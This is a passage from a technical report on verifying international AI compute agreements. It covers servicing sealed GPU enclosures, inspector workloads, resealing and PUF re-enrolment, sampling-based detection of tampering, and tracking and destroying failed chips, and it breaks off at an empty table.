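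These rules work partly because terminals are cheap and interchangeable, so a shop can plug in a spare and send the broken one to a specialist. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, the accelerators in a 72-GPU rack would cost more than $2 million, so few operators would keep a spare rack for every one under repair. The rules are also meant mainly to stop criminals, who have far fewer resources than a state.

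### Switching off the tamper response

Repairing a tamper-responsive enclosure without triggering the response requires a command that suspends it. That command becomes a target, because an attacker who can issue it no longer has to drill past the sensors undetected.

One defence is to require approval from both the operator and the verifier. The enclosure could generate a new random number for each request and open safely only after both had signed a message containing that number, the enclosure's serial number and a time limit. The random number would prevent anyone from reusing an old permission, and the serial number would prevent a permission for one enclosure from being used on another. Harack and colleagues propose a similar division of authority for data leaving a facility, which the hardware would encrypt with one key from each side so that neither could read it alone.

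Splitting the authority has two drawbacks. A verifier who refuses to sign can leave the prover with broken machines. The parties could give a neutral body a third signing key and require any two signatures out of three, but then the prover would only have to corrupt the neutral body. The second drawback is more basic. While the permission lasts, a technician is working on an open machine that still contains valid keys and won't react to a probe.

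The other defence is to erase the keys at every opening, authorised or not. Stealing the authority to open an enclosure would then be much less useful, but every accelerator in the enclosure would need a new key afterwards. With 9 to 25 openings a day, the operator and verifier would have to register 72 to 200 new keys a day if each enclosure held eight accelerators, or 650 to 1,800 if each held 72. Software could do most of this, but the verifier would need to be sure that each new key came from a genuine, unaltered machine.

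Some keys can come from a backup and others shouldn't. Restoring the key to an encrypted drive is harmless if the right people authorise it. A backup of the key that signs attestations would be dangerous, since anyone who obtained it could make another machine impersonate the sealed one. The enclosure should generate that key afresh each time. If the manufacturer has permanently written an identity key into the chip, erasing it might ruin the chip, so the design would need a separate, replaceable key. (These points follow from how the keys work. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on AI hardware.)

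Erasing the keys is therefore the better default for claims about past computing, where the main danger is a forged signature. It isn't enough for claims about what chips will do in future, because those also depend on the enclosure disabling the accelerators when someone breaks in. The command that stops the enclosure from disabling the accelerators during a repair should require both sides' signatures, even if the keys are erased.

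The procedure also needs to cover false alarms. On Entrust's nShield Solo XC card, an abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery or a failed sensor counts as a tamper event and erases the card's unprotected secrets. If the customer can't find the cause, the card has to be destroyed, either on site or by Entrust. This rule is reasonable for a small card, but if it applied to a sealed rack, one faulty temperature sensor could cause a loss of more than $2 million.

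### The cost of two inspectors

Suppose that two inspectors attend every opening and that each opening takes two hours. For 100,000 accelerators with 9 to 25 openings a day, that comes to

9 × 2 × 2 = 36 to 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 inspector-hours a day.

Watching these repairs would take 8 to 23 full-time inspectors, if each works 1,600 hours a year. Doubling that to allow for night shifts, paperwork and walking between buildings gives 16 to 46. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A large AI site would therefore need at least eight times as many.

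The wages would still be small compared with the price of the hardware. If each inspector earns $200,000 a year, their wages would total about $3–9 million a year. The accelerators would cost about $3.1 billion at the H100 price above. Over four years, inspection would add roughly 0.4–1.2% to the cost of the accelerators, which is within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept in typical circumstances.

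Recruiting enough inspectors may be harder than paying them. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Attending every repair on that many GPUs would take about 600 to 1,700 inspectors, all of whom would need to know the hardware well enough to notice when a technician did something odd.

The workload would be much lower if failures were as rare as they were on the Delta supercomputer, with one or two openings a day taking four to eight inspector-hours in total. Opening each rack only at its third failure would also reduce the workload, although each visit would take longer because three GPUs would need replacing instead of one.

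### Waiting for the inspector

Delays can cost much more than wages. If an enclosure has to stay switched off until inspectors arrive, the share of accelerators out of service is

(openings per day × days of waiting × accelerators per enclosure) / total accelerators.

The table applies this to 100,000 accelerators with 9 to 25 openings a day. The last column assumes that a failed accelerator's neighbours keep working.

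| Wait | Whole eight-GPU enclosure off | Whole 72-GPU enclosure off | Only the failed GPU off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.04–0.1% | 0.3–0.9% | about 0.01% |
| 5 days | 0.4–1% | 3–9% | 0.05–0.13% |
| 14 days | 1–3% | 9–25% | 0.13–0.35% |

(The figures for racks are slightly too high at long waits, because a rack that is already off can't fail again.)

A five-day wait would be tolerable for sealed servers. For sealed racks it would be very expensive, unless the rest of the rack kept running, in which case even two weeks would hardly matter. An enclosure should therefore be able to isolate a dead accelerator and keep running under its original seal until someone comes. Tamper alarms and faults in shared parts could still stop the whole rack, so for these the parties might need inspectors who live near the site.

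Regulators differ on whether work should stop when no inspector is there. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces IAEA rules under which safeguards must be consistent with prudent management of a nuclear facility. The agency can't ask a state to shut down a principal facility unless the agency's board explicitly decides to. American slaughterhouses, by contrast, may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, as Scher and colleagues note. A rule that kept every broken rack switched off until an inspector arrived would be closer to the slaughterhouse rule, and would let the verifier harm the prover by being slow.

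### Checking a random sample afterwards

Inspectors may not have to attend every repair. The IAEA uses random inspections at short notice, typically less than 24 or 48 hours, to check material entering and leaving plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator declares all movements, usually daily, and then keeps the items available for inspection for an agreed period, normally one to three working days.

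The holding period is essential because it lets inspectors choose after a repair which enclosures to examine, so the operator has to decide whether to tamper without knowing which ones they will pick. If inspectors instead attended one repair in five, a dishonest operator could see whether they had turned up and tamper only when they hadn't.

Suppose inspectors examine a fraction *f* of repaired enclosures and always recognise tampering when they see it. An operator who has tampered with *k* enclosures escapes detection with probability

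(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If inspectors examine one in five enclosures at random, an operator who tampers with ten has about an 11% chance of escaping detection, compared with 80% for an operator who tampers with only one. Random checks are therefore much better at deterring widespread tampering than at protecting a system that a single altered machine could compromise. They also work only if inspectors can detect tampering after an enclosure has been closed, which is far from certain.

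Examining a fifth of the repairs would reduce the inspectors' work to about 7–20 hours a day, if each examination took as long as attending a repair. Keeping every repaired enclosure idle for one to three days would put 0.07–0.6% of the accelerators out of service if each enclosure held eight GPUs, and 0.6–5.4% if each held a rack. Letting repaired machines return to work at once, and treating their attestations as provisional until the holding period ends, would avoid this idle time.

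### A model procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these precedents and calculations. Nobody has tested it on AI hardware.

1. The operator tries to clear the fault remotely. If that fails, it switches off the faulty accelerator and keeps the rest of the enclosure running.
2. The operator posts a repair request in a shared electronic mailbox, with the enclosure's serial number, the error logs, the part it wants to replace and a proposed time. If the fault isn't urgent, it waits until it can repair several failures in the same rack together.
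3. The verifier has a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, to send inspectors. If none come, the repair goes ahead on camera and inspectors must examine the enclosure afterwards.
4. Before the opening, those present compare the seal with its reference record, list the tools and take a replacement part from a stock that both sides have checked and sealed.
5. The operator and the verifier each sign a permission for that enclosure, valid for a few hours. If the verifier fails to respond, a neutral body may sign in its place. The permission prevents the enclosure from damaging its chips, but the enclosure erases its keys anyway.
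6. The operator's technician does all the physical work. Inspectors watch without touching the hardware, and cameras record from at least two angles in case equipment blocks one of them.
7. The technician puts the removed part in a container, which both sides seal.
8. The technician closes the enclosure and switches the tamper response back on. An inspector, if present, applies the new seal, and both sides record a new reference state. The verifier registers the new keys only after confirming that the tamper response is working.
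9. The enclosure returns to work, but its attestations remain provisional for one to three working days. During that time, inspectors may examine it without warning, even if their colleagues attended the repair.

In an emergency such as a coolant leak, the operator may open the enclosure immediately, but must then report the opening as soon as possible and keep the enclosure out of service until inspectors have examined it.

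## How can anyone check an enclosure after it has been closed again?

Once a technician has replaced a GPU and closed the rack, the old reference state is out of date and the two sides have to agree on a new one. The reseal has to support three claims: the right parts are inside, nobody has added or altered anything else, and the new seal will reveal the next opening. Any of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, an inspector might put a perfect seal on a rack with a probe inside, or a rack with the right contents might have a seal that an expert can remove and put back without detection.

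No single check covers all three claims, so the parties would need several checks, some of which work only while the enclosure is still open.

### Photographs and serial numbers

Scher and Thiergart describe low-tech inspections in which people count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Counting is easy after a repair, because the rack should contain what it did before, with one or two serial numbers changed. But printed serial numbers are easy to copy. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap way to identify chips. The flakes settle in a random pattern that a counterfeiter would struggle to reproduce, so an inspector can check a chip by comparing its glitter with an earlier photograph.

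Photographs of an open tray can reveal an extra chip or wire if inspectors compare them with pictures of an identical tray that both sides have already examined. But photographs show only surfaces. Cold plates cover the GPUs in a liquid-cooled tray, and a device hidden inside another component's casing wouldn't appear. Harack and colleagues warn that hiding things becomes easier as electronics shrink.

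The photographs should be compared with the repair request before anyone closes the rack. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms describes automated systems that compare a nuclear operator's declarations with sensor records. If the two match, the system notifies the operator that they may take a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. A data centre could similarly require a match before the technician replaces the lid.

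### Identifying the new GPU

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training, describes the steps of a chip inspection. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one on record. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip so that people can read it both by eye and through software. The inspector then reads the chip's logs and looks for physical damage to the parts that keep those logs accurate.

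Attestation adds a harder test, in which the verifier sends the new GPU a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that the signer has that GPU's key, but not where the signer is. The signature will still be valid if someone has copied the key or connected the tray to the real GPU in another room. An inspector could rule out a GPU in another room by unplugging the network and connecting directly to the tray, but this would not detect a copied key.

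A verifier can also check the GPU's performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing new devices with known ones when a verifier doubts the manufacturer's specifications. After a repair, the same test might reveal that a GPU with a familiar serial number is a different model, but it would be unlikely to reveal a small malicious circuit added to a genuine GPU.

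### Firmware that measures itself

Firmware is the software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. During a secure start-up, the device calculates a hash of its firmware, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. The verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved version. The parties would need to repeat this check for every replaced part that runs its own firmware, including network cards.

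A verifier who distrusts the chip's designer can't rely on the designer's reference measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier create their own together, by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that protects the prover's private code. For a repair, the parties would have to do this before they need the spare, because the spare may arrive with newer firmware than the part it replaces.

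The method also relies on the firmware to measure itself, so malicious firmware could avoid detection by reporting the approved hash. An independent check may involve stripping down a chip and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run, which destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues expect ordinary attestation to catch at least the less sophisticated tampering.

Even an accurate firmware measurement can soon be out of date, since somebody could load different firmware an hour later. Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. They also propose querying the chip at random times and requiring an answer before anyone could swap the approved firmware back in.

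### New keys

If the enclosure erased its signing key when it was opened, it needs a new one. Registration links the new key to the enclosure, and later signatures can be trusted only if that link is correct. An operator could submit a key from an ordinary computer instead, and every signature made with it would look valid. The inspector should therefore read the new public key directly from the enclosure.

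The enclosure should generate its new key only after the lid is on and the tamper sensors are working, because someone could use a probe to read a key generated while the enclosure was still open. The verifier should also revoke the old key, in case someone stole it during the repair. Revoking a key means rejecting any signature made with it afterwards, and Baker and colleagues point out that revocation is already a common function of cryptographic systems.

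### A seal is only as good as the box

According to the IAEA's glossary, an inspector has to examine the seal, the container and the means of attaching the seal to it. For a server rack, that means checking the side panels, the hinges and the loop of wire or fibre as well as the seal, because someone could unscrew the back panel without touching a seal on the front door.

The agency uses two kinds of seal. Passive seals have no electronics and work only once, so the inspector fits a new one after every opening and records its unique number and the unique markings on its body. Active seals are electronic and reusable, and they log each opening and closing. For a rack that technicians open several times a year, an active seal would save work, but the verifier would have to trust the same device for years.

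Inspectors can avoid lifting a cask of spent fuel to look underneath by attaching a seal between the cask and something immovable. An intact seal shows that the cask hasn't moved since they last examined its base. An inspector could seal a rack to the floor in the same way, and then wouldn't need to pull it out after each repair.

Inspecting a new seal can show that it is genuine and intact. Whether the seal will reveal the next opening depends on how hard that type is to defeat, which experts have to test beforehand by attacking samples. Petrie and Aarne say that people can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War. They think a cheat would still struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

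### Recording a new PUF reading

When an enclosure's wall is a physical unclonable function (PUF), the wall's own electrical properties are the reference for checking it, so there is no separate seal to replace. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes walls that contain a mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each mesh its own pattern of capacitance (the ability to store charge), and the device derives its key from that pattern.

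If a repair disturbs the pattern, somebody has to enrol the PUF again by recording its new readings as the reference. *Theoretical framework for physical unclonable functions, including quantum readout* (2019) assigns enrolment to a "Certifier", who puts a series of challenges to the PUF and records the responses in a table. The Certifier then gives the table to one party and the PUF to the other. In the paper, everyone relies on the Certifier to have done this properly.

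When a factory enrols a new enclosure, the Certifier might be a neutral laboratory. After a repair, the enclosure is in the prover's building, and whoever records the new reading takes over the Certifier's role. If the prover does this alone, it could drill a hole, insert a probe, and then enrol the damaged wall as the reference for later checks. Nothing in enrolment prevents this. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies PUFs to a sensor in a liquid tank, explicitly assumes that the sensor is working correctly while the system records its reference.

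The same work shows why enrolment could be slow. The system has to observe the full range of conditions it will meet later, because an incomplete reference leads to false alarms. For a rack of GPUs, the range would include cold starts and long periods at full load. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* explains that the mesh has to react to an attack but tolerate ordinary environmental changes. A technician might therefore have to run the rack through its temperature range before anyone could rely on the reading. Until then, the enclosure would need guards or cameras.

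A web search found no published work on recording a new reference for an enclosure PUF after servicing. The IAEA's reusable seals are the closest established practice, but they are made to open and close, whereas designers of PUF enclosures have focused on making sure that opening one destroys the key. The possibilities below are inferences from how the devices work.

- Both sides could take the reading together, immediately after inspecting the inside of the wall. Each would then know that the reference came from an undamaged enclosure.
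- The wall could be a disposable cover. The verifier would measure new covers in its own laboratory and bring one to each repair. Fitting a cover would probably bend the mesh and shift the readings slightly, so the parties would still have to take a final reading on the rack, but a large difference from the laboratory reading would be suspicious.
- Each tray could have its own PUF. Replacing a whole tray would then leave the other trays' references undisturbed, and the new tray could arrive with its PUF already enrolled.

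Petrie and Aarne mention another kind of fingerprint, the way radio waves reflect inside an enclosure. Tests of the prototype they cite have so far used only metal probes. After a repair, this method would have the same weakness as a PUF, perhaps to a greater degree, since moving a cable might also change the reflections.

### When continuity of knowledge breaks

Once the enclosure is closed, the hardware can resume answering the verifier's regular cryptographic challenges. But the verifier can't learn from these answers what happened before the challenges restarted. If a technician planted a device during the repair, it would be there for every challenge that followed. Measurements of power and sound have the same limitation. A repaired rack may need a new baseline, which would include any power drawn by something the technician added.

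The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that an item has not changed since someone last verified it. Seals and cameras maintain this record while inspectors are away, so the inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The record sometimes breaks, for instance because a seal snaps by accident or a worker has to cut one in an emergency. The state then has to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available.

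A broken seal doesn't show that anyone has taken nuclear material, so the agency goes back and verifies the material itself. The glossary lists many instruments for this, including detectors that identify material from its gamma rays or neutrons. One scanner can detect a single missing fuel rod in a closed container of spent fuel. If inspectors can't measure the material straight away, they can "freeze" it under seal until they can.

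No comparable instrument exists for an AI chip. According to Harack and colleagues, advanced chips have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image these without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical either, so taking one apart doesn't guarantee anything about another. Inspectors can reliably image much older and simpler chips with a single layer. That might help with a small guarantee processor, if its designers accepted lower performance, but not with a GPU.

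Shavit is more optimistic about inspecting chips. He argues that most physical attacks on a chip's security features would leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging. The two positions differ mostly because Shavit is considering attacks on a chip that was sound when it left the factory, while Harack and colleagues also consider a chip that was altered before the verifier saw it. A repair brings both risks. An inspector can check the GPUs that stayed in the rack for new damage, but a replacement may have no history that the verifier trusts, and it may show no damage even if someone altered it earlier.

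Continuity of knowledge therefore has to begin before the repair, with a sealed stock of spares that both sides have watched since manufacture or at least sampled. To sample them, the verifier would take some at random, remove their layers one at a time, and scan each layer under a microscope. Baker and colleagues think a laboratory could do this much faster, for example by grinding many copies of the same chip down to different layers and scanning all the layers at once.

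The fewer chips a cheat has altered, the more have to be destroyed to find one. *TPAD* (2015), a study of how to detect malicious circuits in chips, gives the example of a batch of 100,000 in which 50 are bad. It calculates that a 99% chance of finding at least one requires destroying 8% of the batch (the usual formula gives nearly 9%). If only one chip is bad, the same chance requires destroying 99% of the batch.

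At the failure rates estimated earlier, an installation of 100,000 accelerators would need roughly 3,300 to 9,100 spares a year. If 50 of those were bad, inspectors would have to use up about 290 to 800 chips in testing to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At $31,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million to $25 million a year, excluding microscopes, compared with $3 million to $9 million for the inspectors' wages. A large site could afford this, but it would only protect against someone altering spares in bulk.

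*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now but hard to scale. It also cites an AI auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples, surprise inspections and continuous monitoring, but Brundage and colleagues describe their highest levels of assurance as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

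For items that are difficult to measure again, IAEA policy is normally to apply two measures, such as a seal and a camera, to increase confidence and reduce the need for re-verification. This is the most useful lesson for AI hardware, where re-verification is an even bigger problem. The two measures should fail for different reasons. A trick that defeats one seal would also defeat an identical one, and two cameras on the same power supply would both stop recording if it failed.

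If both measures fail, the verifier has few good options. It could ask for the enclosure to be frozen, in the IAEA's sense, by switching it off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires the operator to power down hardware when the available methods can't provide enough assurance, and requires inspectors or other approved methods to continually verify that it stays off. But nobody knows how to make the needed measurement, so the parties would eventually have to accept a less thorough inspection, replace the suspect chips with verified spares, or stop relying on that rack's attestations.

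### Taking the hardware to a shared workshop

Harack and colleagues propose a jointly run workshop, which they call a hardware verification facility, where inspections could be more thorough than in the aisle of a data centre. It could hold large or delicate test equipment, and would be particularly useful for checking circuit boards, cables, seals and PUF walls, whose features are far larger than a transistor. It wouldn't solve the problem of imaging an advanced chip without damaging it.

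Harack and colleagues expect the trips to be moderately costly for containerised data centres. If each trip takes a week, including transport, an installation of 100,000 accelerators with 9 to 25 openings a day would have 63 to 175 enclosures away at any time. The share of the installation's accelerators out of service depends on what has to travel.

| Sent to the facility after each repair | Accelerators out of service |
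|---|---|
| Four-GPU tray | 0.3–0.7% |
| Eight-GPU server | 0.5–1.4% |
| 72-GPU rack | 4.5–13% |

(The week is an assumption. A facility on the same site might take a day, which would divide these figures by seven.)

A container with 288 GPUs would have about 10 to 26 failures a year. Sending it in for a week after each failure would keep it away for between a fifth and half of the year, so the operator would have to let failures build up and repair them together. One week-long visit a year would keep the container away for about 2% of the time, and an average of 1.6–4.4% of its GPUs would be out of service between visits.

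The rack also needs protection in transit. It is unplugged in the lorry, so it can't answer challenges, and a battery-powered tamper sensor works only until the battery runs down. A PUF wall would help because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, such an enclosure protects its contents even without power. This covers the trip to the facility. For the return trip, the engineers would need to enrol the wall again before the rack left the building, which is the easiest place for both sides to do it together.

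Shavit suggests either sending inspectors to the chips or bringing the chips in, depending on how many sampled chips are in one place. Chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, so it makes sense to transport a single sampled chip, but a visit may be cheaper if a site has several. A 72-GPU rack is much harder to move than a server, but its trays slide out.

### How many altered enclosures does a cheat need?

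*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers, get access to them from the operator, and check each one for tampering. The earlier calculation of random checks on repaired enclosures assumed that inspectors always recognise tampering when they see it.

To allow for tests that miss some tampering, let *d* be the chance that inspectors examine any one altered enclosure multiplied by the chance that they recognise the tampering when they do. If a cheat needs to alter *k* enclosures and each is caught or missed independently, the chance of catching at least one is

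1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

If inspectors examine one enclosure in five with a perfect test, *d* is 0.2 and, as before, they have an 89% chance of catching a cheat who alters ten enclosures. If the test detected tampering only half the time, they would have to examine two in five to have the same chance.

| Chance of catching each altered enclosure (*d*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
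| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even weak checks work well when a prover has to alter a lot of hardware to cheat. A prover who wanted to divert 10,000 accelerators to a secret training run would have to alter 139 sealed racks. With *d* at only 2%, inspectors would have a 94% chance of finding at least one altered rack. With eight-GPU enclosures, the prover would have to alter 1,250 enclosures and would almost certainly be caught.

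The assumption of independence overstates the chance of detection, because a prover would probably use the same method on every enclosure, and the inspectors' test may not work on that method at all. If there is a 50% chance that the test is useless against the method and a 50% chance that it catches each altered enclosure with probability 0.4, the average *d* is still 0.2. But with ten altered enclosures, the overall chance of detection is just under 50%, not the 89% that independence would give, and altering more of them would barely change it. Using several unrelated tests would help more than applying one test to a larger sample.

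Sampling also gives little protection when an attacker needs to alter only one enclosure. Harack and colleagues give the example of a third party who uses a single modified device to get inside the trusted boundary around a group of AI chips and read large amounts of sensitive data that the chips have decrypted. In that case *k* is 1 and the chance of detection is *d*. To be 95% sure of finding the device, inspectors would have to examine at least 95% of the enclosures, using a test that almost never misses.

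Repeating the checks would improve the odds. If inspectors examined a random fifth of all enclosures every quarter with a perfect test, they would have a 97% chance of reaching any particular one within four years. But reaching it would take five quarters on average, and the data could be long gone by then. For 100,000 accelerators in eight-GPU enclosures, inspectors would also have to examine about 27 enclosures a day. If they had to open each one, inspections would cause more openings than repairs do, and each enclosure would have to be resealed afterward.

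Limiting what a single enclosure can access may be more practical. If each one has its own keys and decrypts only the data it needs, an intruder who wants a whole model has to get into many of them, and random checks become effective again. This favours smaller enclosures, but only up to a point, because chips that train or run a large model together have to share a lot of data.

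## What happens to the failed parts that leave?

An installation of 100,000 GPUs that replaces 3.3–9% of them each year removes about 3,300 to 9,000 units annually. Under a normal service contract, the operator sends these back to the maker. A verifier has reason to worry that a removed part might carry keys or data out of the enclosure, and that a GPU the operator has declared dead might work again where nobody is monitoring it.

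### From error log to shipping label

A return starts with diagnosis. NVIDIA's *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide to returning data-centre GPUs, asks the customer to save a log of the fault and run a program that tests the GPU's arithmetic and its entire memory. (RMA stands for "return material authorization", the maker's permission to send a part back.) If the GPU passes the test or is too broken to run it, NVIDIA wants evidence that the fault is in the GPU and not the server. It suggests removing and refitting the GPU, swapping in one known to work, and trying the suspect GPU in a different system.

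In a sealed cluster, those swaps could require opening the enclosure several times for one repair, and trying the GPU in another server would mean opening a second enclosure. A test bench in a guarded room would avoid that. NVIDIA also asks which application was running and how to reproduce the failure, and a prover may not want to share either.

According to NVIDIA's support guide, a return begins only after NVIDIA engineers confirm that it is needed. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its own-brand servers, NVIDIA ships a replacement by the next business day and may do so before it gets the old part back. The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the old part to the carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, NVIDIA bills them for the replacement at list price, unless it has agreed in writing to extend the deadline or waive the return.

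The ten-day limit would conflict with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires 14 days' notice for transfers. If a return counts as a transfer, the operator would have to give notice before the replacement arrived or negotiate an extension each time. The same terms cover only unmodified products, and they are void if the customer removes the original hardware case. An operator that added a governance enclosure would therefore need NVIDIA's consent to keep its support.

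NVIDIA may use refurbished parts in its repairs. A GPU that fails in one sealed enclosure could therefore arrive at another as a spare, so any record of failed chips has to include their return to the maker and where they go next.

### Removing secrets from a part that no longer works

HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives and firmware storage keep theirs, and permanently written keys also remain. NVIDIA makes customers responsible for removing their own data before a return. The server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is stricter. Its *Data Privacy & Media Handling* prohibits customers from returning storage that contains sensitive data, so they have to wipe, encrypt or keep it.

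A broken drive or GPU may not respond to the commands that would wipe it, so the operator has to prepare before anything fails. If a drive has been encrypted since it was first used and its key is stored elsewhere in the enclosure, destroying the key makes the data unreadable even if the drive no longer works. Similarly, if the guarantee processor holds the keys used to sign governance claims, none of them leave the enclosure with a failed accelerator.

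An identity key permanently written into the GPU is harder to deal with, because it may be impossible to erase. The verifier should revoke the key as soon as the GPU is removed from the enclosure, so that anyone who later extracts it in a laboratory can't use it to impersonate a monitored chip. But revocation doesn't stop the GPU from computing, so an owner who doesn't need attestations could still use it to train a model.

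### How dead is a failed GPU?

Sometimes "failed" means only that a GPU has passed a limit in a warranty policy. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, one reason to return a GPU for a memory fault is an uncorrectable error in a memory bank where the GPU has already replaced eight faulty rows. The GPU raises a flag, and NVIDIA accepts the return if its test program confirms the fault. Such a GPU is too unreliable for a large training job, but it may still do useful work for someone willing to restart it occasionally. The same is true of a GPU that an operator removes because it sometimes produces wrong results.

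GPUs that really have stopped working can often be repaired, judging by the repair business that has grown in China. The United States has banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China since 2022, and NVIDIA can't legally repair restricted products there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies that do these repairs. One in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. It tests its repairs in a room that can hold 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the GPU's original price.

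The work includes software testing, fan repairs, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by a hardware reviewer, also found independent shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. (Some gaming cards are banned too, so the technique may not carry over to accelerators with HBM.)

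By their own figures, the two Shenzhen firms could handle 8,400 chips a year at full capacity, which is close to the upper estimate for an installation of 100,000 GPUs. Neither firm gave a success rate, and a GPU with a broken fan is much easier to repair than one with a failed memory stack. NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the firms' customers evidently find the repairs worth paying for.

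A limited number of H200s have since entered China legally, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million, so buyers still have reason to go to great lengths for scarce hardware.

Whether a broken GPU is worth repairing depends largely on whether its owner can get another. Outside China, according to the Reuters report, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years, so few owners have a reason to pay for delicate circuit-board repairs. A state that had agreed to limit its chips would be in much the same position as the Chinese buyers. It would get a working replacement for every GPU it reported as failed, and any failed GPU it managed to repair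 would be an extra chip that the verifier didn't know about.

### A register of failed chips

The draft treaty would count broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so a prover would gain nothing by declaring a chip dead. But someone has to keep a register of where each chip is between its removal and its destruction.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database that tracks each chip from manufacture, recording its serial number, owners, declared use and transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a rule that the last holder on record is responsible if a chip goes missing. When a failed chip is returned, this rule would give the operator a strong reason to get a signed receipt from the carrier, and the carrier a reason to get one from the maker.

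Baker and colleagues propose checking such records by sampling AI chips at random. The verifier would use inspections, video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers to confirm each sampled chip's location and owner at any point from manufacture to destruction. This would be difficult for existing chips, because nobody has tracked them from the start.

Failed chips are also unusually easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a cheater could move a serial number from one chip to another or hand over a replica with the right markings. They recommend checking serial numbers first and then having the running chip sign an attestation, which a dead GPU can't do.

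Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that were already gone. They advise inspectors to check that equipment works, which would expose such a copy in a data centre but not in a storeroom of failed GPUs, where the genuine parts aren't expected to work either.

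The two sides can reduce this problem by recording each GPU's identity while it still works. On installation, they would link its serial number, its cryptographic identity and a physical fingerprint, such as a photograph of glitter stuck to the package. When the GPU fails, inspectors would have it sign a challenge if it still can, and compare its fingerprint with the one on record if it can't. They would seal it in a container before it left their sight. This design is inferred from the checks above, and nobody has published a trial of it.

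### Making sure that a chip stays dead

Scher and Thiergart point out that it is easy to show that AI chips aren't running, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. Chips piled on a table, for example, are plainly not training anything. But this only holds while someone is watching the chips, and a repairable GPU could be back in a server within days.

A more permanent option is to destroy the failed parts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* borrows the idea of an elimination facility, which would report how many chips it had received and destroyed, admit inspectors, and run surveillance equipment while they were away. It also suggests storing chips for a period before elimination as a possible alternative. At an installation of 100,000 GPUs, about 275 to 750 failed units would accumulate in a month of storage. Inspectors could then check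 the whole batch against the register and watch its destruction in one visit.

They would need to check which parts the machine had destroyed. If repairers can salvage silicon from a dead board, snapping the board in half isn't enough. The machine has to break the processor and preferably the memory stacks too.

### What a 5% gap would mean

Suppose the register is good but imperfect, and 5% of removed units have no certificate of destruction and no confirmed location. For 100,000 GPUs with one GPU removed per failure, the number unaccounted for each year is

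100,000 × 3.3% × 5% = 165 to 100,000 × 9% × 5% = 450.

A single year's gap would be 10 to 28 times the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Even if only one in ten of the missing GPUs could be revived, that would yield roughly 16 to 45 working GPUs. To keep the gap to 16 chips a year, the register would have to account for 99.5–99.8% of removed units.

The draft treaty would also ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. If each missing GPU worked at about 40% of an H100's peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 165 of them would reach that threshold in about 25 weeks and 450 in about nine. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that all of them work and that their owner can connect them properly. Still, the missing chips could matter under a treaty this strict, though they would hardly matter under a looser agreement meant only to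 detect training runs on tens of thousands of chips.

The gap is larger if technicians remove healthy GPUs along with the failed one. The table assumes each removed unit contains one failed GPU.

| Replaceable unit | GPUs leaving a year | Missing at a 5% gap | Missing GPUs that never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
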